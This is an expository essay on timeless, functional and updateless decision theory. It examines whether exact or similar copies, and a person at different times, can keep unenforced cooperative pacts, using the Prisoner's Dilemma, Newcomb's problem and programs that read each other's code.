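# Timeless decision theory and binding pacts between copies and between selves at different times

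## The problem: an agreement that nothing enforces

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher, published in 2010. Two closely related theories, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), share its main idea. Defenders of these theories hold that agents who reason in the same way can keep an agreement that benefits them all, even if they never communicate, nobody punishes a breach and no mechanism forces them to keep it. Such an agreement is a timeless pact, a pattern of cooperation that each party keeps because it reasons as the others do.

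Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of a person, and the two sit in separate rooms, each with a "cooperate" button and a "defect" button. They cannot talk, and they play only once. Each cares only about their own reward. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but either does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

Now take a single person who decides on Monday to put $100 into her retirement savings when her pay arrives on Tuesday. The plan works only if she follows through on Tuesday, but by then she will have the money and want to spend it.

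An enforceable contract would settle both cases, but neither the copies nor the saver can make one. The copies have no way to agree on terms. Even if they had exchanged promises beforehand, neither could see what the other chose before pressing its own button, and no court would hear a complaint afterwards. The saver can write down terms on Monday, but on Tuesday only she can enforce them, and by then she wants to break them. She could involve someone else, such as an employer who moves the $100 before she sees it, but the saving would then depend on the employer rather than on her agreement with herself.

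### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The copies face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most histories of the game, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, in which a prosecutor tempts each to confess and incriminate the other. Flood and Dresher were studying non-cooperative games, in which players cannot make binding agreements.

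In the table below, the number before the comma is your own payoff and the number after it is the other player's.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 7, 7 | 1, 10 |
| **You defect** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 10 by defecting and 7 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 4 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 3 in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperating. You can reach this conclusion without knowing the other player's payoffs or guessing what they will do. The other player can reason the same way, and if you both defect, you each get 4 instead of the 7 you would each have got by cooperating.

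Any four payoffs ranked in the same order (lone defector highest, then joint cooperators, joint defectors and lone cooperator) produce the dilemma. With these particular numbers, cooperating lowers your payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6, whatever the other player does, as in a trade where each of you owns something the other values twice as much. A promise doesn't change the payoffs, but an enforced fine of more than 3 for defecting would make cooperation the dominant choice.

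### Causal and evidential decision theory

Dominance reasoning can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He forgets that studying makes him more likely to pass. A sound calculation has to let the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the act, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence should count.

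The calculation itself is common ground. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes it in a form that leaves the dispute open:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

Here *a* is the act, the sum runs over every way *w* the world might be, u(w) is the utility of *w*, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for the agent's degree of belief in *w* supposing *a*.

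In evidential decision theory (EDT), the placeholder is the ordinary conditional probability of *w* given that the agent does *a*. An agent who follows EDT picks the act that would be the best news. In causal decision theory (CDT), the placeholder is a causal probability, which holds fixed everything the act cannot influence. *Causal decision theories*, a page on the research site Alignment Forum, describes the procedure as imagining the world at the moment of action, changing only the agent's physical act, and letting the laws of physics run forward from there. An agent who follows CDT picks the act with the best expected effects.

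The two theories agree on most choices, since an act that tends to cause a good result is usually also a sign of one. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected you to take both.

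Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and that utility is measured in dollars. On the evidential calculation, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore favours one box, and would still favour it if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time. The causal calculation doesn't use her accuracy, because your choice cannot alter what she has already done. If *p* is your probability that the million is in the box, one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and both are worth $1,000 more, so CDT favours both boxes whatever *p* is.

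Both camps accept that people who take one box tend to leave with $1 million and people who take two tend to leave with $1,000. Evidential theorists count this against CDT. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes gains $1,000 by taking both, whatever the boxes contain. Some also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person who expected to face the problem would train herself beforehand to take one box, even though taking one box would still be irrational. This view is awkward because an agent who holds it wants in advance to be someone who will take one box, though she will have reason to take both when the time comes.

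The copies are in the same position. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately David Lewis, pointed out in the late 1970s that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each twin, with the other's choice replacing the prediction. An agent who follows EDT and is certain that its copy will match it compares 7 for mutual cooperation with 4 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An agent who follows CDT defects because its choice has no causal effect on its copy's choice.

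### Dynamic inconsistency

The saver's difficulty is similar but has a different source. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one plan in advance and a different act when the time comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that a person who chooses the best plan for spending over some period generally will not follow it if she is free to reconsider, even if all her expectations about her desires and means come true.

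The reason is how people discount the future. Suppose the saver gives half weight to anything that happens after today. Spending the $100 would bring her 6 units of enjoyment on Tuesday, and saving it would bring her 10 in old age. On Monday both are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans to save. On Tuesday the spending is immediate and gets full weight, so she compares 6 with 5 and spends, even though she has learned nothing new overnight.

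Strotz proved that a person escapes this conflict only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that a pleasure *t* days away has the weight *k* to the power *t* for some fixed number *k*. The relative weight of two dates then stays the same as both draw nearer, so someone dividing her spending between 1957 and 1958 makes the same division in 1957 as she would have made in 1956. Strotz considered this a very special way of discounting that needed a rationale to be realistic, and he offered one. Later experiments suggest that people often don't discount this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reviews psychological research in which humans and other animals come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small reward gets close.

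The problem can also arise without impatience or any change in the agent's tastes, as in a case that Meacham discusses from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. She values each piece at the fraction of the apple it contains, so the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, which she values at 10. Accepting or refusing any one piece can't change whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she does better by accepting at every offer. She therefore accepts them all and ends at −9, as she could have foreseen.

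### Two senses of binding

Eve and the saver would both benefit from binding themselves, that is, from making a later act certain in advance. Meacham distinguishes two things this can mean.

One is an extra act, available at some point in the sequence of choices, that fixes what follows. Meacham adds to each decision point one "binding act" for every complete strategy, and each act leads straight to that strategy's outcome. If Satan lets Eve commit herself to stopping after a thousand pieces, she can do so and stay in Eden with nearly the whole apple. Other ways of binding oneself are cruder. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and sail on. A worker joins a savings scheme that requires a month's notice to leave and charges a penalty for withdrawals. Strotz calls this precommitment, and he includes both irrevocable arrangements and penalties that a person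 sets up for her future self.

The other is resolve. A resolute agent has no additional options, only the strength to carry out whatever plan it has made. Meacham argues that resolve, unlike Satan's offer, doesn't help an agent who follows standard decision theory, causal or evidential. If the plan agrees with the theory at every step, the agent would have done the same things without resolve, and if the plan conflicts with the theory at some step, an agent who carries it out has stopped following the theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's loss on her lack of binding options rather than on her decision theory, but Meacham rejects this defence.

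Resolve can therefore replace a binding device only if it is sometimes rational to do what looks worse at the moment of acting. Strotz thought it irrational to keep to an old plan merely because it was once the best when a better one is now available. He held that a person who cannot precommit should choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. For the saver, this means accepting on Monday that she will spend the money on Tuesday. By contrast, the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue, in different ways, that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if the plan doesn't change any of the payoffs.

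### Superrationality and the timeless theories

A separate line of thought began with different players instead of one person over time. In June 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma that he had sent by letter to twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice to play against the nineteen others for real money. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues that if reasoning determines an answer, it determines the same answer for everyone in the same position, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Such reasoners can therefore only all cooperate, for $57 each, or all defect, for $19 each, and the first is better. He calls reasoners superrational if they take into account that they belong to a group of superrational reasoners. The players do not communicate,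 and a player who changes her mind changes only her estimate of the others' answers, not the answers themselves.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to the argument. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The result does not refute the argument for players who really do reason alike, but it shows that Hofstadter could not assume intelligent players in a symmetrical set-up would do so. He grants that a player who believes her choice is independent of the others' should defect.

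Hofstadter never turned the idea into a general theory. Yudkowsky's TDT was one attempt to do so. An agent that follows TDT chooses as though it were fixing the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation runs. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the core of TDT to Hofstadter's point that one can reason about how people decide, including how similar their way of deciding is to one's own. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed UDT on the same site in 2009. An agent that follows UDT acts on the plan that looked best before it made any observations. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented FDT as the successor to TDT.

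Under all three theories, the copies have a reason to cooperate that they lack under CDT. The theories seem to help the saver too, since she has the same habits of thought when she plans on Monday as when she acts on Tuesday. But the copies choose under identical conditions, whereas the saver values the money differently on Tuesday than she did on Monday. When, if ever, can shared reasoning replace a binding device?

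## Two identical copies choosing at the same moment

Shared reasoning is most likely to replace a binding device when the two parties are exact copies. Suppose an AI system is a deterministic program, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. It wants money for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. Someone makes a perfect copy, moves it far away, and gives both twins identical inputs: the same simulated room, whiteboard, markers and explanation of the rules. Each twin can either have $1,000,000 sent to the other or take $1,000 for itself. They choose at the same moment, too far apart for a signal from one to reach the other in time, even at the speed of light.

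The table shows what you receive if you are one of the twins.

| | Your twin sends | Your twin takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You send** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the same payoffs for a dilemma between psychological twins and treats each dollar as one unit of utility. Sending is the cooperative act, and taking pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the twins are software, they match exactly and will press the same button unless a machine breaks down, just as they would write the same words on their whiteboards.

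### A node for the computation

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) builds on causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influences the second. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, you set its node to that value, cut the arrows leading into it, and recompute everything downstream. Everything else keeps the probability it had. Pearl writes this operation as do(variable = value), and it is often called surgery on the diagram.

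Yudkowsky argues that ordinary diagrams leave something out, even when nobody has a decision to make. In his example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same instant. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, but haven't done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each answer a probability of one half for each screen. If the screens were independent, there would be a one in four chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, and you would be foolish to bet on that. Yet the standard rules treat the screens as independent, because you already know the full physical state of both machines and no signal can pass between them. The rules would be right for a pair of dice, because once you knew everything about how each die started out, you would learn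 nothing more about one from seeing how the other landed.

The remedy is to add a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. You can learn the value of this node only through some machine or person that does the multiplication. In an earlier post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky says the same approach works for slightly unreliable calculators. If two of them show 56,088 for 123 × 456 and a third shows 56,086, you trust the majority about the true product, and so about what a fourth will probably show. For Yudkowsky, the node represents your uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, not a physical influence on the displays. A reasoner who saw every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need it.

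A decision can go into the diagram in the same way. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, whose output varies with its inputs, from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has a single fixed output. The twins run the same algorithm on the same inputs, so one computation determines both acts. The diagram shows this computation as a single node, with one arrow to your act and another to your twin's. The two acts together determine your payoff.

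An agent that follows TDT considers what would happen under each possible output of this node. If the output is "send", both twins send and the agent receives $1,000,000. If the output is "take", both twins take and the agent receives $1,000. The agent sends because that result is better. Its twin reasons the same way and also sends, though neither has heard from the other.

A twin that is sure the other will send may be tempted to switch and take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same temptation in Newcomb's problem, where an agent has become nearly certain that the opaque box is full. They answer that switching would itself be an output of the computation. A twin that imagines switching must therefore imagine the other switching too, which leaves it comparing $1,000 with $1,000,000 again. Since neither twin can break the pact alone, the pact needs no penalty to hold them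 to it.

### The formula, and where CDT differs

Yudkowsky and Soares write the procedure for FDT as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, which covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as ordinary facts. *G* is the diagram of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed, which here is the room and the rules. *A* is the set of available acts, and *a* is one of them. *V* is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value, and argmax picks the act with the highest expected value.

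On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the procedure produces. On the right, the quotation marks (Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining) turn it into the name of the node that represents this procedure's output in the agent's own diagram. The self-reference is harmless because the agent needs a node for its output but doesn't need to know the output in advance. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 also shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

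The diagram *G* has to include more than causal arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe can therefore depend on the same function without either affecting the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris had displayed something else, a scribe copying its display would have written something else. Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence, since if the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green.

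The corresponding formula for CDT is:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

ACT is the node for the agent's own physical act, and OBS = x records what it has observed. Intervening on ACT cuts the arrow that joins it to the shared computation, so the twin's act doesn't change. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize the difference between CDT and FDT as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A CDT agent also updates its beliefs on *x*, whereas an FDT agent uses *x* to select which node to set. This second difference doesn't affect the twins' choice, since they observe the same things.

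### The case for taking the $1,000

As in Newcomb's problem, the causal calculation favours taking the extra $1,000, whatever probability you give to your twin's sending. If that probability is 1%, for example, sending is worth $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000.

A causal theorist can make the same case without a formula. Your twin is far away and you can't affect what it does, so either $1,000,000 is coming to you or it isn't. Yudkowsky, setting out Newcomb's problem, imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box but cannot signal to you. If that friend were in your twin's room instead, she would hope that you take the $1,000, whichever button she saw the twin press. Twins who take end up poorer than twins who send, but on this view each chose correctly, because taking added $1,000 and sending would have added nothing.

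Like the person who trains herself to take one box, an agent that follows CDT would alter its own program to send if it heard of the experiment before the copying, because the copy would inherit the alteration. The philosopher William MacAskill defends a broader version of this idea in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposes a "global" CDT that evaluates acts and characters separately, each by its expected effects, so defecting can be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperator. Most of the advantages he lists for cooperators, such as repeated games and a good reputation, are missing when isolated twins play once. Altering the program before the copying would still work, but it is a binding device, whereas the timeless theories are meant to produce cooperation even between twins who first hear of the dilemma after the copying.

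Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument depends on what you hold fixed. They compare imagining that your act changes while your twin's stays the same to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If you instead hold fixed the link between the twins, sending gives the better result.

Soares (2022) repeats the point in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, written to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had described twins able to write on each other's whiteboards across light years. Soares says both sides refuse dominated options and disagree only about which possibilities belong in the table. If the program runs correctly on both machines, one twin never sends while the other takes, so the only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Carlsmith answers that it still feels like magic for a choice here to settle what happens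 so far away. Soares disagrees because he takes "you" to refer to both copies at once.

This reply shows that dominance can't settle the dispute by itself, because the theories differ on which comparisons count. It doesn't show that FDT's comparison is the right one. The figures in the causal calculation are a more serious problem for CDT, because an agent that knows its twin will match it should expect $1,000,000 if it sends, not $10,000.

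Yudkowsky shows how such figures can cost an agent money in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the opaque box has been full on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and a causal agent that hasn't predicted its own choice thinks the box is 63% likely to be full now. The agent is offered a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100, at five for one, that the opaque box is full. It presses the button and loses the bet, because the box is empty for anyone who takes both. It can avoid this mistake by working out beforehand that it will take both boxes. It then correctly forecasts what it would get by taking both, but still not what it would get by taking only one.

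Self-knowledge doesn't help in a case that Soares and Levinstein take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has already perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and you will die if you meet him. You value your life at $1,000. For $1, you can buy a coin whose tosses even Death cannot predict. If you let the coin decide where you go, you have an even chance of surviving. Otherwise, you are certain to die. An agent that follows CDT holds Death's location fixed when it compares the two cities, so at least one of them always seems to be worth $500 or more, while the coin seems to be worth $499. On the versions of CDT that James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius defend, the agent therefore declines the coin and dies. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version might buy it. But the example shows that an agent can lose a great deal by reasoning as if a connection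 it knows about did not exist, and an agent that follows CDT reasons the same way about its twin.

### Why EDT also cooperates

An EDT agent also compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and sends, but it needs only that one act is good evidence of the other, whereas an FDT agent sends because a single computation produces both acts.

Soares and Levinstein separate the two reasons with a blackmail case. A predictor with a reputation for honesty knows whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 and truthfully explains that she sends it only if the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. An agent that follows EDT pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that the house is clear. But paying doesn't remove any termites, and only makes the agent someone who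 receives such letters when its house is clear instead of when it is infested. An agent that follows FDT refuses, because its diagram has arrows from its decision to the prediction, and from there to the letter, but none to the termites.

EDT has another problem when an agent is certain what it will do. If the agent is already sure it will take the $1,000, sending has probability zero, and ordinary probabilities conditional on sending are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent cannot consider the alternative, so it does what it expected to do, however bad that is. FDT avoids this because an agent can set a node to any value, including one it is sure the node doesn't have.

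### Supposing an output the program cannot have

This freedom creates a problem, because the twins' program has exactly one possible output given these inputs. If that output is "send", the statement that the program outputs "take" is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is false. To evaluate taking, the agent must therefore ask what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a counterpossible. Classical logic doesn't help the agent here, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The supposition implies that both twins would get $1,000, but it also implies that both would get $1 billion.

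Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT needs counterpossibles and that nobody has a satisfactory account of them. They call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula takes the diagram as given. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no equivalent method for finding what depends on the output of a computation. Soares and Levinstein likewise say that FDT needs a fuller theory to succeed.

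MacAskill argues that the problem is more than a missing method. He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, and if one mathematical truth fails, either mathematics is radically different or every proposition is true. In either case, he pictures a world without atoms, electrons or anything of value. If a different output from the twins' program led to such a world, every output except the actual one would look worthless. Whatever the program did would therefore count as best, and FDT would give the twins no guidance. MacAskill concludes that until its defenders explain what they are supposing, FDT is less a new decision theory than a "promissory note". He also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, though that doubt matters more for agents who differ than for exact copies.

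Part of the answer to MacAskill is that an FDT agent sets one node in its graph and recomputes whatever lies downstream, rather than searching for the closest world in which arithmetic fails. Yudkowsky and Soares compare its hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which help the agent choose and need not describe any possible world. No arrow runs from the twins' program to arithmetic or physics, so the atoms and the money remain. Soares and Levinstein add that any acceptable theory of these hypotheticals must make all instances of the same function change together, which is enough to determine the answer for the twins. But the arrows still need a justification, and drawing them simply because they make the twins cooperate assumes the conclusion.

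Yudkowsky's own defence is that all but one of an agent's options are impossible, but while deciding, the agent doesn't yet know which one is possible. Mathematicians are often in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares note that they can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The defence is weaker for a CDT agent that imagines taking while its twin sends, because the agent could already know that this can't happen.

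This explains why it makes sense to consider both outputs, but not how to work out what follows from each. It also seems to fail for a program that can predict its own output before choosing. Yudkowsky replies that the agent doesn't know its decision as a logical fact while it admits even the tiniest chance that more thought would change it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some defenders of FDT hope to replace surgery with ordinary conditioning on logical facts. That would bring the theory closer to EDT, and it too would require probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements, which nobody has yet defined.

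Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, replied to MacAskill that FDT was partly vague by design because the name was meant to cover a family of theories. He prefers to defend UDT, which clearly defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior. He concedes that this standard doesn't yet handle multiplayer games or uncertainty about logical facts. The twins' case involves both, so his reply doesn't settle it.

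### Does CDT suppose impossible things too?

Defenders of FDT also argue that the same objection applies to CDT. The past and the laws of nature allow a deterministic agent only one physical act, yet a CDT agent compares several acts and imagines performing each. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to controlling the output of a function applies equally to controlling one's own movements.

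Other researchers' work on causation supports part of this claim. Gallow (2022) explains in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories must give up one of two natural beliefs about a choice you did not make: that choosing differently would not have broken any law of nature, or that it would not have required the universe to start out differently. Gallow offers a theory that keeps both. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* reports a widespread view that giving up either belief causes trouble for CDT, but expresses doubt that Gallow has succeeded.

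The two theories' difficulties differ slightly. One can consistently describe a world in which a law of nature fails for a moment, but not one in which a function returns a value that it doesn't return. A causal theorist can even coherently describe one twin taking while the other sends. The program outputs "send" on both machines, and some outside force presses the "take" button on one of them. Yudkowsky has an imaginary causal theorist propose this test for Newcomb's problem, as the only proper way to picture the choice one did not make.

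But the twin wants to know what will happen if its own reasoning ends in "take", not what would happen if something interfered with its button. If its reasoning ends there, so does the other twin's. FDT is more convincing on this point, even without a logic for its suppositions. That gap also matters less here than it might elsewhere, because both sides agree that the twins will actually end up with either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.

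### What the set-up gives the twins

The pact depends on the twins running the same computation on the same inputs, so that neither can break it alone. If a light in one room signalled that the other twin had already chosen, their inputs would differ, so they would no longer be doing the same computation and their outputs could differ. The twins must also choose at the same moment, so that neither has already received its benefit when it has to do its part. Because the payoffs are symmetric, the same output is best for both, and they have no terms to negotiate.

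Two identical copies choosing at the same moment can keep only agreements that require both to do the same thing. If someone offered them $10,000,000 each to press different buttons, they would fail because both would press the same one.

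## Agents that are similar but not identical

Suppose your twin reads the rules of the game in a different font, has forgotten a childhood memory that you still have, and is better at basketball. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues that such differences barely weaken the case for cooperating, because none of them affects how either of you reasons about the game. As differences build up, though, your choice becomes weaker evidence of your twin's, which raises the question of how alike two agents have to be for the argument to hold.

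An agent that follows EDT can calculate an exact answer from the payoffs. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make.

EU(cooperate) = 7p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 6p

EU(defect) = 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p

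Cooperating and defecting have equal expected value when *p* is 0.75, so an EDT agent cooperates if *p* is higher than that. At 80%, for example, the expected value is 5.8 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the game where each twin can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000, an EDT agent cooperates if the match probability is above 50.05%.

Whether you should cooperate depends on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you do than if you defect. *p* should not be confused with the rate at which two agents agree. Two strangers who each defect nine times in ten, for unrelated reasons, agree 82% of the time, yet neither one's choice is evidence about the other's. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 3 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 6, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it goes with a rise of more than 50 percentage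 points in the probability that the other player cooperates. A player who reasons exactly as you do half the time and tosses a fair coin the rest of the time is at that threshold.

Your choice is also weaker evidence of what the other player will do if you already know a lot about them. Oesterheld thinks this is usually true between people, who can often guess what others will do from what they know of human psychology. He would cooperate in some circumstances, but doubts that people are often similar enough to justify it.

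### Why a correlation is not enough for FDT

An FDT agent can't simply compare *p* with 0.75, because two agents can match for reasons unrelated to shared reasoning. Oesterheld retells Yudkowsky's example in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. The cause is a gene that makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Chewing protects people whether or not they have the gene. Among those with it, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among those without it, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of non-chewers.

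A simple version of EDT avoids gum, since chewing is evidence of having the gene. An FDT agent chews, because its decision has no effect on its genes. (Oesterheld adds that EDT may also recommend chewing if the gene works through a craving, since a choice based on reading the studies is then poor evidence about the gene.)

The same thing can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose you and your brother make the same choice 80% of the time, but only because you share a gene for generosity. The simple version of EDT cooperates because of this correlation, while FDT treats your brother's choice as fixed and defects.

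In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) nevertheless says that an FDT agent should cooperate at 80%, using the payoffs above. In his calculation, setting the agent's own decision function to "cooperate" makes the opponent cooperate with probability 0.8. That is correct if the 80% measures how far one decision procedure depends on the other, but not if it is only how often the two agents agree. Topper says the biggest open problem in FDT is that there is no method for detecting such dependence in raw data.

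Oesterheld suggests judging whether agents' decisions correlate by looking at their reasons. If you do something only because of a certain consideration, you can't infer anything from your act about people who don't care about it. Someone who cooperates because of Hofstadter's argument should expect nothing in return from nineteen players who make fun of it. By this test, a stranger who has worked through the same argument may be a better partner than a brother who has never heard of it. But the test is informal, and Oesterheld suspects that no simple principle describes how decisions correlate in general.

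### Does changing one algorithm change another?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that there may be nothing for such a method to detect. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) starts from the logically impossible suppositions that FDT requires. Your brother's algorithm resembles yours in some ways and differs in others, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no possible basis for saying whether his output would be different if yours were. He raises the same question about Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two versions of a language model made by Anthropic. The objection also applies to Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the person choosing.

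One possible repair is to ask what you would expect about the other agent if you learned your own algorithm's output. But learning that your algorithm outputs "chew" would also lead you to expect that you have the gene, so this brings back the mistake about gum. You could instead limit the question to the outputs of other algorithms, since a gene is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog replies with a case where smoking is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether you have a lung lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Under the restricted rule, you would still avoid smoking, because smoking is evidence about that algorithm's output.

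FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as a shared sense of humour, without reducing to a correlation between decisions. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any such measure exists, and cites an example from MacAskill in which it is unclear even whether two algorithms are the same. A foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It might be running the same algorithm in a different notation, or a different algorithm that reverses the sign of every answer. MacAskill thinks which it is depends only on how people interpret the display.

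A defender of FDT has replied that the calculators are alike in the way that matters, because knowing what one shows helps you work out what the other shows. The defender also describes how an agent could prove such a link without using statistics. In the example, you are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. Your program is written in C, and your twin's is written in an invented language that is identical to C except that capital and small letters have swapped roles.

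If your program cooperates in your situation, there is a complete record of the steps by which it does so. Exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout that record gives a valid record of the same program cooperating in the blue room. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so your twin cooperates too. By the same argument, if you defect, your twin defects. You are choosing between 7 if you both cooperate and 4 if you both defect, so you cooperate.

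This proof is a good answer to the claim that FDT applies only to exact copies. It also avoids the mistake about gum, because it doesn't let you infer anything about a gene. It works whenever you can show that one agent's program and situation convert into the other's, provided the swapped details make no difference. If the program contained a special rule for red rooms, the exchanged record would no longer be valid.

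But nobody knows how to convert one brother's reasoning into the other's, or a run of one Claude model into a run of the next. The method also gives either a proof or nothing, so it can't show that your brother's choice depends partly on yours. And it still requires supposing things that are logically impossible, as FDT does with exact copies.

FDT's defenders have also proposed counting a correlation only if it would survive a change in the agent's program. The correlation with a predictor who studies the agent would survive, since she would study the new program instead. The proposal doesn't help with your brother, because rewriting your program would leave his unchanged.

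### Programs that read each other

Agents may not need to be alike if each can see how the other will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

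Tennenholtz, like others before him, found that a simple program can sustain cooperation. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit it, each gets 7, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 4.

CliqueBot requires agents to be even more alike than the argument about the coloured rooms does, since one extra space in the code makes it defect. A program could instead run the other's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulation contains another and neither finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a solution by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer in which each program has a small chance of acting without running the simulation.

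Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs because numbers can encode them. Two FairBots that meet seem to be stuck, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

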